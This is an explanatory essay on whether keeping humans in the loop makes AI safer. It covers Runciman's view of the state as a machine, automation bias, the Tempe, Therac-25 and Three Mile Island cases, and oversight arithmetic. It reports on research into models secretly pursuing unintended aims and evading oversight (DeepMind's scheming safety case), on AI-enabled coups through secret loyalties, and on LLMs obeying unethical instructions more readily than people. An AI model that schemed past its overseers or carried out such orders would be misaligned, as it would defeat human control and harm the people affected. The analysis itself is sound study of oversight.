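# Whether keeping humans in the loop makes AI safer or makes catastrophic error more likely

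## The question, its terms and Runciman's picture of the state

Human oversight of AI means having people supervise a machine that makes or recommends decisions, with the power to step in when it goes wrong. Courts, welfare offices, hospitals and armed forces use it, and lawmakers often want more of it. Researchers and officials disagree about how much safer it makes AI. People who can stop a machine's mistakes also overlook them, add mistakes of their own and come to depend on the machine. The British political theorist David Runciman has raised the same problem about whole countries by describing the state as a machine whose parts are people.

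In July 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI.

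Suppose an officer working under such a law uses an AI system that analyses drone footage and phone intercepts. The system mistakes a clinic for an enemy command post and recommends a strike. If the officer notices the ambulances and refuses, a person has prevented a massacre. But if the system correctly identifies the clinic and advises against a strike, an officer who is sure the enemy is hiding there can overrule it and kill the patients. The officer might also approve a mistaken strike after approving forty sound recommendations that week. The strike then goes ahead as it would have without the officer, but everyone further up the chain of command believes somebody checked.

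### In the loop, on the loop, and how to score a reviewer

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons makes much the same distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), the directive separates semi-autonomous systems (in the loop) from supervised ones, whose operators can monitor and halt an attack (on the loop). Humans are out of the loop when weapons select and engage targets with no further human intervention. US policy does not prohibit such weapons, according to the 2026 edition of the same primer.

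In practice, the two arrangements differ when the officer does nothing. If the officer is asleep, the missile does not launch with a human in the loop, but it does with a human on the loop. The House bill's wording, "oversight, approval, or", seems loose enough to allow either arrangement. The bill exempts missile defence, presumably because an interceptor crew has too little time to approve anything.

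A job title does not determine which arrangement is really in force. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 Durham Constabulary began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently went along with the tool. The EDPS interprets this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence. It argues that when reviewers rely that heavily on recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

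Two measures help show whether a human reviewer is effective or only there for show. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. A wrong override occurs when the reviewer rejects a correct output. Suppose a system issues 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who stops 30 of the 50 has a catch rate of 60 per cent. But if the same reviewer also rejects 40 of the 950 correct recommendations, the total is 60 mistakes (20 missed and 40 added), compared with 50 for the machine alone.

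Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *w* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. With the figures above, *w* is 4.2 per cent and would have to fall below about 3.2 per cent to meet this condition. The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve, because there are fewer wrong outputs to catch and more right ones to override by mistake. If a machine errs once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who catches that error but wrongly overrides two other outputs doubles the number of mistakes.

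Organisations do not always collect the figures they would need for this calculation. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends tracking "error detection rate" and "override frequency". The error detection rate is close to the catch rate, but an organisation can compute it only where it knows the right answers. One way to know them is to plant faulty outputs, which the checklist also recommends. Override frequency counts good and bad overrides together, and a low figure may mean either that the machine makes few errors or that the reviewer has stopped reading its outputs.

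Counting mistakes also ignores differences in how serious they are. Most errors are ordinary, meaning frequent, small and repairable, like a benefit claim that an office wrongly refuses and later pays. A catastrophic error does very great harm that nobody can undo. A reviewer could add ten ordinary errors for every one removed and still be worth having, if the one removed was the strike on the clinic. A reviewer can also correct hundreds of ordinary errors and still do more harm than good by making a single catastrophic one.

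A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, offers a reason to expect the first of those outcomes, even if a machine decides better than a human 99.99 per cent of the time. According to the post, human biases are fairly predictable and there is a limit to how insane a balanced person's wrong decision will be, whereas a machine can be wrong "in a far more dramatic way". On this view, a reviewer who contributes nothing in thousands of cases may still be worth employing to refuse the one absurd output that any sane person would refuse. The argument depends heavily on the reviewer being balanced. It also covers only how bad a person's decision will be, and leaves aside how far the effects reach. An officer commanding an army can do harm that no private person could, even if both are sane.

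### Hobbes's automaton

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that people have lived for several centuries among superhuman machines of their own making, namely states and corporations. He takes the idea from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, during the upheaval around the English Civil War. Hobbes began the book with automata, engines that move themselves "by springs and wheeles as doth a watch". He reasoned that if the heart is only a spring, the nerves strings and the joints wheels, then human art can imitate a living body, and even a man. The state is this artificial man, bigger and stronger than a natural one. People assemble it for their own protection and serve as its moving parts.

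Runciman then tries out several modern words for the state. "Robot" fails because nobody can touch a state. "Algorithm" fits better, because the state is an intangible procedure with tangible results, like a recipe that produces food. The historian George Dyson read *Leviathan* as a forecast of distributed artificial intelligence, a brain with citizens as its cells. Runciman likes this idea but rejects it, because Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought people were, if anything, stupider in groups than alone.

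Runciman settles on the term "artificial agent" for something people built that decides and acts as a unit. Corporations are artificial agents, and AIs may be too. Hobbes's own phrase was "artificial person", from the Latin *persona*, a mask. The audience attributes words to the mask, although somebody behind it is always speaking. In the same way, when a minister signs a treaty, the country is bound by it long after the minister has left office. The exact term matters because even sympathetic readers overlook it. Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, summarises the book as the story of two earlier "artificial intelligences", the state and the corporation. But in Runciman's first chapter, the state can bring about more than its members can, yet has no advantage over them in thinking.

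Any group can have strength without judgement, or the reverse. Runciman describes a management-training exercise that requires both, in which a team must cross an imaginary river on a few scraps of paper. The team has to make itself into a bridge and agree on how to do it. Other groups have only one of the two. The slaves who hauled stone for the pyramids supplied strength but had no say in the work, while a firm of architects makes collective decisions and leaves the lifting to others.

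The same separation explains why a state can choose both well and badly. Hobbes had lived through civil war and wanted a mechanism that would keep the peace whoever was running it. He preferred monarchy. He knew a monarch might be an idiot, but thought an idiot in charge was better than an endless violent quarrel over who should rule. His design therefore includes no test of the decisions people make, and the mechanism puts the same force behind a foolish choice as a wise one. Registers, payrolls and chains of command have been used for both vaccination campaigns and genocides. Runciman writes that the state's decisions will be "recognisably human, for better and for worse", with consequences on a scale no human could reach.

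Human parts, unlike springs, can also refuse to act. In a November 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, available as the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, Runciman described nuclear deterrence as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to believe that it will not swerve. A state can make that belief more credible by taking people out of the process, "because the robot won't have qualms". He suggested that this is why China is investing so heavily in AI weapons, but offered no evidence in the conversation for this reading of Chinese motives. The argument about deterrence does not depend on it. A government that removes human hesitation to make its threats more credible also removes something that might stop a war begun by mistake.

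A strong state with only ordinary judgement has room to improve. In the book's closing lines, which Steve Donoghue quotes in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, Runciman suggests that people whom the state keeps safer might be able to make it smarter, and that a smarter state might keep them safer. AI, which those lines do not mention, is an obvious tool for making the state smarter, but using it that way is a gamble because people rely on the state for their safety and on AI to improve the state's judgement. If the arrangement fails, people become less capable and the state becomes more dangerous.

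### Objections to the analogy

Donoghue thinks the comparison has a central flaw. States and corporations consist of human beings and cannot exist apart from them, he argues, while AI increasingly exists apart from its makers and often works in ways they do not understand. Runciman anticipated this objection and concedes its premise. His introduction grants that states and corporations have not yet escaped "entirely from their human origins and make-up", and a later passage, quoted in Kirkus Reviews (2023), calls humans the source of the state's "ability to function". But his comparison rests on agency, the capacity to act in the world, which a thing can have whatever its parts are made of.

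That reply defends the comparison, but Runciman's use of it still has a problem. He treats the rise of states and corporations as a "First Singularity", an earlier transformation of human life by artificial agents, and looks to it for guidance about AI. But every machine in that history depended on clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, who could refuse, tire or die. Humanity's survival of those machines is therefore weak evidence about machines that don't need people. Runciman comes close to saying this when he wonders whether thinking machines will let the state do without its human parts. If they do, the state will be like AI in this respect, and the difference Donoghue points to will disappear.

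People can also challenge a state. Merion West's review of *The Handover* criticizes Runciman for describing states and corporations as operating independently of their members while ignoring civil disobedience and protest. This criticism bears directly on oversight because a clerk can respond to a plea and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated system has no way to consider an appeal unless somebody has built one in.

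Runciman has not entirely overlooked this point. According to a reviewer in Australian Book Review, his earlier book *Confronting Leviathan* concluded that states hold life-and-death power over us and that "we have power over them", since our will constitutes them. Eagleton (2023), a critic of *The Handover*, reports in *David Runciman's armchair politics* that the book presents a trade-off in which giving AI more political power would bring better answers but worse accountability, and widening public participation would do the reverse. The trade-off may be less stark. In *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), published by Engelsberg Ideas, Bryan Appleyard quotes a passage from the book on the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, which raises the hope that a well-run democracy could reach a collective intelligence that Hobbes's Leviathan could not. Public participation would then improve the answers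 as well as accountability.

Still, the people who run a machine can hear an appeal but may not. Runciman's example is the migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar. Plenty of people stood above them in the chain of command, yet their treatment, he writes, had more in common with the use of construction materials than with a shared enterprise.

In the *New Statesman*, Eagleton objects to the word "we". Runciman writes that we built states for our convenience, and that the human parts of the machine "join in willingly". Eagleton asks whether this "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, the West Africans whom the French state subjugated, or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred. He calls the process "a smash-and-grab". Donoghue reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He writes that power shaped states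 and profit shaped corporations, and that neither came into being as a tool for making people safer.

"Willingly" is too generous a word for how most people came to live under a state. The book's introduction does list colonial exploitation and global wars among the horrors states and corporations can unleash, and a review of *Confronting Leviathan* in the New Statesman (2022) credits Runciman with observing that many theorists of the state wrote mainly to keep the masses out of collective decisions. But Runciman treats colonial exploitation as something that happens when the machines "go wrong". The opening chapters do not answer Eagleton's charge that the machines were working as their owners intended.

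The correction matters for oversight because the people inside the machine are often not the people it acts on. Colonial administrations had humans in the loop at every level, who approved what was done to others. The officer with the targeting system is in a similar position. The patients in the clinic have no part in the decision, and their safety depends on whether the officer's side would count their deaths as an error.

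## The case for leaving the decision with people

There are four arguments for giving an officer, rather than a targeting system, the final say on a strike. First, only people notice when they have asked the wrong question. Second, people and machines make different mistakes, so fewer get past both. Third, people can refuse an order, which limits what a ruler can do with an army or a civil service. Fourth, a person can be held responsible for the result. These arguments are hardest to defend when an AI is more accurate than people at everything it is asked. The arguments from refusal and responsibility still hold in that case, because neither depends on who is right more often. The wrong-question argument holds only in a narrower form than Runciman gives it, and the argument from different mistakes gets weaker as machines improve.

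### The wrong question

In a passage of *The Handover* quoted on the technology site Loose Wire Blog, Runciman writes that catastrophe is possible whenever a machine decides what happens next, however intelligent its reasoning, because only people can sense when they have asked the wrong question or should not be in the contest at all. His argument also depends on the premises that a machine works on the task somebody gives it and that this task does not include asking whether it is worth doing.

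A more accurate answer does not help if the question was the wrong one to ask. Suppose an army asks its targeting system to find the command posts in a town, and engineers cut the system's error rate by three quarters. If the town has no bearing on the outcome of the war, or if the government should have accepted a ceasefire last month, attacking is still a mistake, and the army now carries it out more efficiently. The extra accuracy may even do harm, because commanders act faster on answers they trust.

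Medical statisticians face the same problem. Significance, a statistics magazine, contrasts two kinds of clinical trial. An explanatory trial excludes many patients to keep the rest alike, while a pragmatic trial admits a broad range in the hope that its result will hold for the wider population. A doctor whose patients are old and have several illnesses needs the pragmatic kind. A larger explanatory trial would only give a more precise figure for people unlike those patients.

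People do not reliably notice when they are answering the wrong question, even when it is their job. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, complained to the Royal Statistical Society that too many statisticians applied sound techniques without considering in depth whether they were answering the right question. Governments can make the same mistake with far more at stake. Eagleton reports that *The Handover* discusses the British public's refusal to believe, before the invasion of Iraq, that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The public was right, but whether an invasion would make anybody safer was a separate question. Britain went to war even though people held every post from which somebody could have pressed that question.

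The claim that only people can question the task they are given has become less plausible since 2023. Language models now often point out a false premise or ask what the user is trying to achieve, and a system told to plan an assault could reply that a ceasefire would serve the stated aim better. But somebody still has to supply the aim. A government can ask a very accurate AI which question it should ask, but the reply will be good or bad relative to some purpose, such as ending the war quickly, winning it or staying in office. Unless ultimate purposes can be correct or incorrect, which philosophers dispute, accuracy provides no basis for choosing between them.

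This is still a good reason for people to set the aims and keep the power to call off the contest, but a much weaker reason for having a person approve each strike. The narrower argument is also less vulnerable to Loose Wire Blog's objection that automated weapons may react within milliseconds and that an army that waits for its generals could face annihilation. An officer cannot usefully approve each shot at that speed, but governments normally have days or months to decide whether to fight, unless they have already handed retaliation to the same machines.

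### Answers and decisions

Runciman advises distinguishing machines that give answers from machines that make decisions. This is one of his book's few prescriptions, according to the New Yorker's review, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*. A system that reports a 93 per cent chance that a building is a command post has given an answer, which changes nothing until somebody acts on it. If a missile launches automatically whenever the figure passes 90, the system has made a decision.

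A machine doesn't have to be intelligent to decide things. Runciman points out that a thermostat turns on the heating without understanding what it is doing or why. He compares the Leviathan to a set of dice, which will settle a matter but may not settle it correctly, and contrasts it with a smartphone, which solves problems. So a machine can be the best available source of answers without being entitled to decide. A government could consult it on everything and still leave each decision to an official.

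The New Yorker's reviewer objects that the line between an answer and a decision is blurry and easily crossed. AI systems can also learn to deceive the people they advise. Even without deception, a system that puts "93 per cent" next to the word "strike" has already selected the evidence and framed the choice. If the officer has two minutes and no other information, the answer is more or less the decision. Durham police officers kept the final say over custody but frequently went along with the risk tool, so they had come close to handing it the decision even though nobody had changed the rules.

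Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, warns that people who rely on unexplained answers build up "intellectual debt", and that machine learning is quickly adding to it. His example of the benefits of such answers is aspirin, which was discovered in the late nineteenth century but not explained until the late twentieth. Doctors were right to prescribe it in the meantime because they could see, in thousands of cases, whether their patients' pain went away. A president who receives a warning of nuclear attack has no such record to go on.

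Runciman's line is still worth drawing, because a person with grounds for doubt can stop a launch that requires a human act. But those grounds have to come from a source other than the machine. The New Yorker's reviewer wonders whether the Cold War subordinates who declined to start a nuclear exchange, most famously the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, would have held out against a state that ran on machine advice. Doubting a warning, as they did, might be easier than doubting a system whose advice had been right about everything else for ten years.

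### Different mistakes

A person can add protection even when they are much less accurate than the machine. Suppose an army's drones fly over 1,000 clinics, and the targeting system would wrongly recommend striking 10 of them. An officer working alone would strike 100. If a strike requires both to agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, the army would hit about one clinic instead of 10, because the officer would approve only about a tenth of the system's mistaken recommendations.

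The chance that the machine and the person are both wrong is the chance that the machine is wrong multiplied by the chance that the person is wrong *when the machine is*. The officer's average accuracy matters much less than this second chance. If smoke over the town misleads both the officer and the cameras, or if the officer and the machine rely on the same faulty intercept, that chance rises towards 100 per cent and the officer adds almost nothing. Mistakes that several judges make together because they share a source, a method or a bias are called correlated errors.

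Human errors may be manageable as well as different. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post argues that people's mistakes have limits and that we can partly correct for every bias we know about. But the arithmetic also works if the second judge is an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, though that is hard to arrange if both have learned from similar data.

If the officer is wrong equally often about real command posts, this protection also makes the army forgo a tenth of its sound strikes. That loss is easy to accept when the alternative is hitting clinics, but the same error rate would be disastrous in missile defence, where a wrong refusal lets a warhead through. Requiring a person's agreement makes sense where wrongly doing nothing is less harmful than wrongly acting, and the clearest case is launching nuclear weapons on an uncertain warning.

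As with any reviewer, a person checking the machine's decisions does less good relative to the harm as the machine improves. An officer checking a system that wrongly recommends striking one clinic in 100,000 prevents very few wrongful strikes and still blocks a tenth of the sound ones. In a collection of expert views published by Pew Research Center (2023), the computer scientist Raymond Perrault said that human control becomes more important as the AI becomes more likely to be wrong and as the consequences of a bad decision get worse. Better AI removes much of the first reason for human control but leaves the second. The argument that people and machines make different mistakes therefore holds up longest for rare decisions where failure would be catastrophic, and only while people can still catch some of the remaining errors.

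### Refusing an order

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, bases its warning on the argument that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, so power is always spread among many people. Throughout history, their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd, has been a crucial check on rulers.

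AI that surpassed human experts, with robots for physical work, could replace all of these people. It would not be blindly loyal to leaders by default, and the paper predicts pressure to make it follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want loyal systems, and a war or an emergency reduces scrutiny. If leaders obtained such systems, one person or a small group could stage a coup without winning anyone else over. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little, because the new ruler would not need the strikers' labour. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped.

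AI could enable a coup even if nobody built it for that purpose. In one scenario described by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, a country buys robot soldiers during rising tension with a rival. Developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will therefore obey some illegal orders. The paper also describes the dangers of secret loyalties in AI systems and of exclusive access to the most powerful ones. All of these dangers involve AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the case rests on reasoning and scenarios because no such coup has happened.

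The historical record of refusal is mixed. One of the paper's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. Their refusal still helped turn opinion against Nixon, who resigned the following August. Forethought also counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, provided that other forces stayed out of the way, so a coup can succeed even when a large majority of the army disapproves. Soldiers independent enough to refuse to join a coup could also stage one, whereas machines that reliably obeyed the law would not.

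Machines seem more likely than people to carry out unethical instructions. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people give instructions in ordinary language to human agents and to large language models. The models were far more likely than the human agents to comply with fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not end it. Cheating in an experiment is very different from shooting protesters, and the models are now more than a year old, but the result is still evidence against assuming that a machine would refuse an order that a person would refuse.

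Developers could train machines to refuse to help with a coup, as Forethought recommends, but one difficulty is deciding when they should refuse. By default, an AI system has less context than a person and is easier to fool, so a president might win its help by falsely reporting that parliament had already fallen to terrorists. Training it to defer to the courts would not solve the problem. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the government and the legislature, a human army would probably ignore it, but fully deferential machines would help the judges take power.

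The many thousands of people in an army each have their own conscience, but an army of identical AI systems has the equivalent of one, controlled by whoever controls the training. The paper proposes ways to restore that variety. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers. Junior officers would each command a small group of weapons, or several people would have to approve orders to a large group. More tentatively, the paper suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

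This check therefore depends on having many people whose cooperation the ruler needs and cannot easily replace. One human in the loop is not enough, because the person who approves each strike may be a general planning a coup, or somebody that general picked. Greater accuracy does not weaken this argument, and greater capability makes it more urgent, because machines can then do more of the work for which rulers now need people.

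### Somebody to hold responsible

After a strike on a clinic, survivors can demand an explanation from the officer who ordered it, and a court can punish the officer if the explanation is bad enough. Officers who know this have a reason to be careful. Nobody can shame or imprison a targeting system. If the system decides, the argument goes, the programmer will blame the data, the commander will blame the programmer, and the survivors will get no explanation.

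However, a state or a company can also carry responsibility, and it can pay compensation whether or not anyone names an official. The Irish Times (2023) quotes Runciman's conclusion that the modern world depends on "collective agencies that can take decisions and carry responsibility for those decisions". If a hospital's AI misses a tumour, the patient may do better with a claim against the hospital than with one against an overworked radiologist. The case for a named person has to rest on individual punishment and conscience, because a hospital cannot go to prison or worry about a decision before making it.

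People risk naming the wrong person as responsible. In their conversation, Lewis and Runciman discussed how people look for a human decision-maker in a complicated system because finding one is more comfortable. Runciman's example was nuclear war. He said a mad leader's order would take effect only because states have built elaborate machinery to carry it out, though people imagine the leader as the cause. He wanted voters to keep dangerous people out of office and governments to change the machinery. Blaming only the leader would leave the machinery in place for the next leader.

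Punishment also comes too late for the worst errors. After a nuclear exchange there may be no court left to hold a trial, so a sense of responsibility has to influence the person deciding before they act. Lewis recalled a proposal to place the launch code in the heart of a bodyguard who follows the president everywhere. The president would have to kill this familiar person by hand before killing tens of thousands of strangers. Runciman doubted that this would stop Donald Trump. Still, the proposal shows that the argument depends on the decision-maker's ability to feel the weight of an act before committing it, and people differ a great deal in that ability.

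Even if an AI were more accurate than a person, somebody would still need to answer to the survivors of a strike. Runciman accepts that AI may be right more often, but sees worse accountability as the trade-off. Holding a person responsible makes decisions safer only if that person had the time, information and authority to decide differently. If an army punishes an officer who had twenty seconds to decide and never saw the intercepts, the next strike will be no safer.

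## The case that a human reviewer can make disaster more likely

An officer who has twenty seconds to decide and can't see the intercepted communications will approve nearly everything the targeting system recommends. The army may then make the same mistakes it would have made without a reviewer. Some critics of human oversight go further and argue that a reviewer can make a disaster more likely.

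A low catch rate is enough to show that human review does little good, but to show that it does harm, a critic has to identify something that gets worse because the reviewer is there. The most obvious possibility is that the reviewer overrides a correct decision. Critics also describe three harms that a reviewer can cause without overriding anything. An institution may deploy a system it would otherwise have refused, designers may leave out a safeguard, and investigators may blame the operator and leave the machine unchanged.

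### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias leads people to accept the machine's bad recommendations and to overlook problems it did not flag. Following the machine is often reasonable, though it can look like laziness. Suppose the targeting system is right 99 per cent of the time about whether a building is a command post, the officer is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right eleven times out of twelve. An officer who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore defer every time, but will then catch none of the system's errors.

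Attention also fails when faults are rare. If a system errs once in 10,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 200 a day, a wrong one will turn up about every ten working weeks, and careful reading in between will catch nothing. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result "calibration debt". With each satisfactory use, people's reliance on a system grows faster than its reliability warrants, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The organisation may first discover the problem when the stakes are high. Their paper is a perspective piece and offers no new data on how common this is. Aviation provides more direct evidence. According to research cited by Elish (2019) in *Moral Crumple Zones*, pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and their skills fade too.

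Some reviewers could not keep up even with perfect attention. An officer who gets 2,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes the same point about Gmail's spam protection. In the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says that the human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, and that people may not be good at deciding which accounts to ban in the first place.

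Even an officer who stops only one mistaken strike in twenty is better than no reviewer, as long as the officer blocks no sound strikes. The danger comes from what other people do if they believe the officer stops nineteen in twenty.

### A reason to approve the system

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate. For example, if critics object that an agency's proposed risk score for defendants is unreliable, the agency can reply that a judge will make the final decision. The objection then loses much of its force, although the score is no more reliable than before.

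One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they did not treat it as decisive. The court's conditions suggest that judges' discretion mattered to its decision, but we cannot know whether it would have banned the score without that discretion.

The effect on safety depends on how much the promise of review increases use of the system. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the system's mistakes, 40 per cent get through. If the promise leads agencies to use the system more than two and a half times as much, more mistakes will reach the public than would have without review. If an agency would otherwise have refused the system, every mistake the reviewer misses is an additional one.

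This calculation leaves out the mistakes people make without the system. If judges made better decisions with a risk score than without one, even when they reviewed the score poorly, then persuading the agency to adopt it would have done some good. Green's argument is therefore strongest against systems that agencies should have rejected.

AI companies can rely on human oversight in a similar way. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered the risk that the model could do severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do this, the model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less stealthy. Tests suggested that the model fell short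 of these requirements.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected that DeepMind had not adequately specified what this oversight involved in practice. They also thought the comparison with employees was weak because AI systems act faster, are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time, and may produce more output than people can realistically review. Human reviewers are also subject to automation bias, time pressure, alert fatigue and manipulation by what the model writes.

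People under ordinary oversight have also caused enormous harm without hiding what they were doing. Barrett and colleagues cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code, but this example is weaker because the loss is well below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

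The review gives good reasons to doubt that oversight would have contained a misaligned model. It does not show that confidence in oversight led to a deployment, because Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

### Safeguards that designers leave out

A mechanical lock might stop 99 out of 100 dangerous malfunctions, while an operator might stop 60. If a designer counts the operator as the safeguard and leaves out the lock, 40 malfunctions get through instead of one.

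Something similar happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's self-driving software disabled the modified Volvo's own safety features when it took control. Elish reports that the Volvo's brakes would otherwise probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver, a human on the loop, was looking down until just before the impact. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, Uber said it had turned off emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving, and relied on the driver to intervene.

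Uber used a driver in place of automatic emergency braking. Removing only the driver would have left the car with neither. Her presence made the car more dangerous only if Uber would otherwise have left that braking on or kept the car off public roads. Both seem likely, since few companies would have tested an empty car that could not brake in an emergency.

### Who takes the blame

Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if that operator had little control over what happened.

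Elish's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how hard it can be to apportion blame. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, and the other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much. They wrongly overrode the automatic response by shutting off emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading instruments, and its managers had known about a troublesome pipe for weeks without shutting down the reactor to fix it.

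Certification rules can also push blame towards the operator. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, but if the handover causes a crash, only the pilot counts as having failed under these rules.

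Elish makes a good case that operators take too much of the blame, but there is less evidence that machines go unrepaired as a result. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island stressed human failures but still recommended designing control rooms around the people who use them. Airbus had begun replacing the faulty type of sensor before Flight 447 crashed, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish also names the Therac-25 as a case in which the manufacturer took the blame.

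### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using a current about 100 times as strong as in electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the raw beam could burn through a patient's body.

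*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Operators had become used to the machine stopping. Many of its error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. When the software treated a fault as minor, it only paused treatment, and the operator could press P to resume up to five times before a full reset. A therapist at one clinic said there were about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. One operator testified that most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

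In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the Therac-25 stopped after five seconds and displayed "H-tilt" and "no dose". The operator pressed P to try again four times, with the same result each time, and the machine then blocked further attempts. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. AECL later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

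The next March, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software missed changes that an operator made within about eight seconds, so the screen showed the correction while part of the machine kept the old settings. She started the beam and saw "Malfunction 54", with a reading far below the prescribed dose, so she pressed P to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient, who had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help. The second beam hit him, and he died five months later.

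Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same correction with another patient and saw the same message. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and rushed in to the patient, who was moaning for help, but he died. The first beam had already done the damage when the message appeared, so the habit of continuing past such messages cannot explain his death, and even a perfectly attentive operator could not have prevented it.

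Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25's interface "a side issue". The overdose overwhelmed the sensors, which registered a low dose, so operators could not tell what had happened. The earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error but also had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, students' unusual typing on a Therac-20 blew fuses but injured nobody. AECL had left many such protections out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

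The Therac-25 therefore fits the three arguments less neatly than its reputation suggests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a notice that the machine was equivalent to products already on sale, and the investigation contains no evidence that an operator's presence persuaded officials to accept it. The investigation also doesn't give the operator's presence as AECL's reason for dropping the locks. After the Hamilton accident, AECL asked clinics to check the turntable by eye, but only while it modified the switches. An independent consultant, and later Canadian officials, recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time. Blaming operators did not delay repairs either. AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused a patient's burns.

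The operators added danger more directly by restarting the machine after it had paused automatically. This happened at Hamilton, in the first Tyler accident and again at Yakima in 1987. Each restart wrongly overrode the pause and exposed a patient to another dose.

### Whether sham oversight is worse than none

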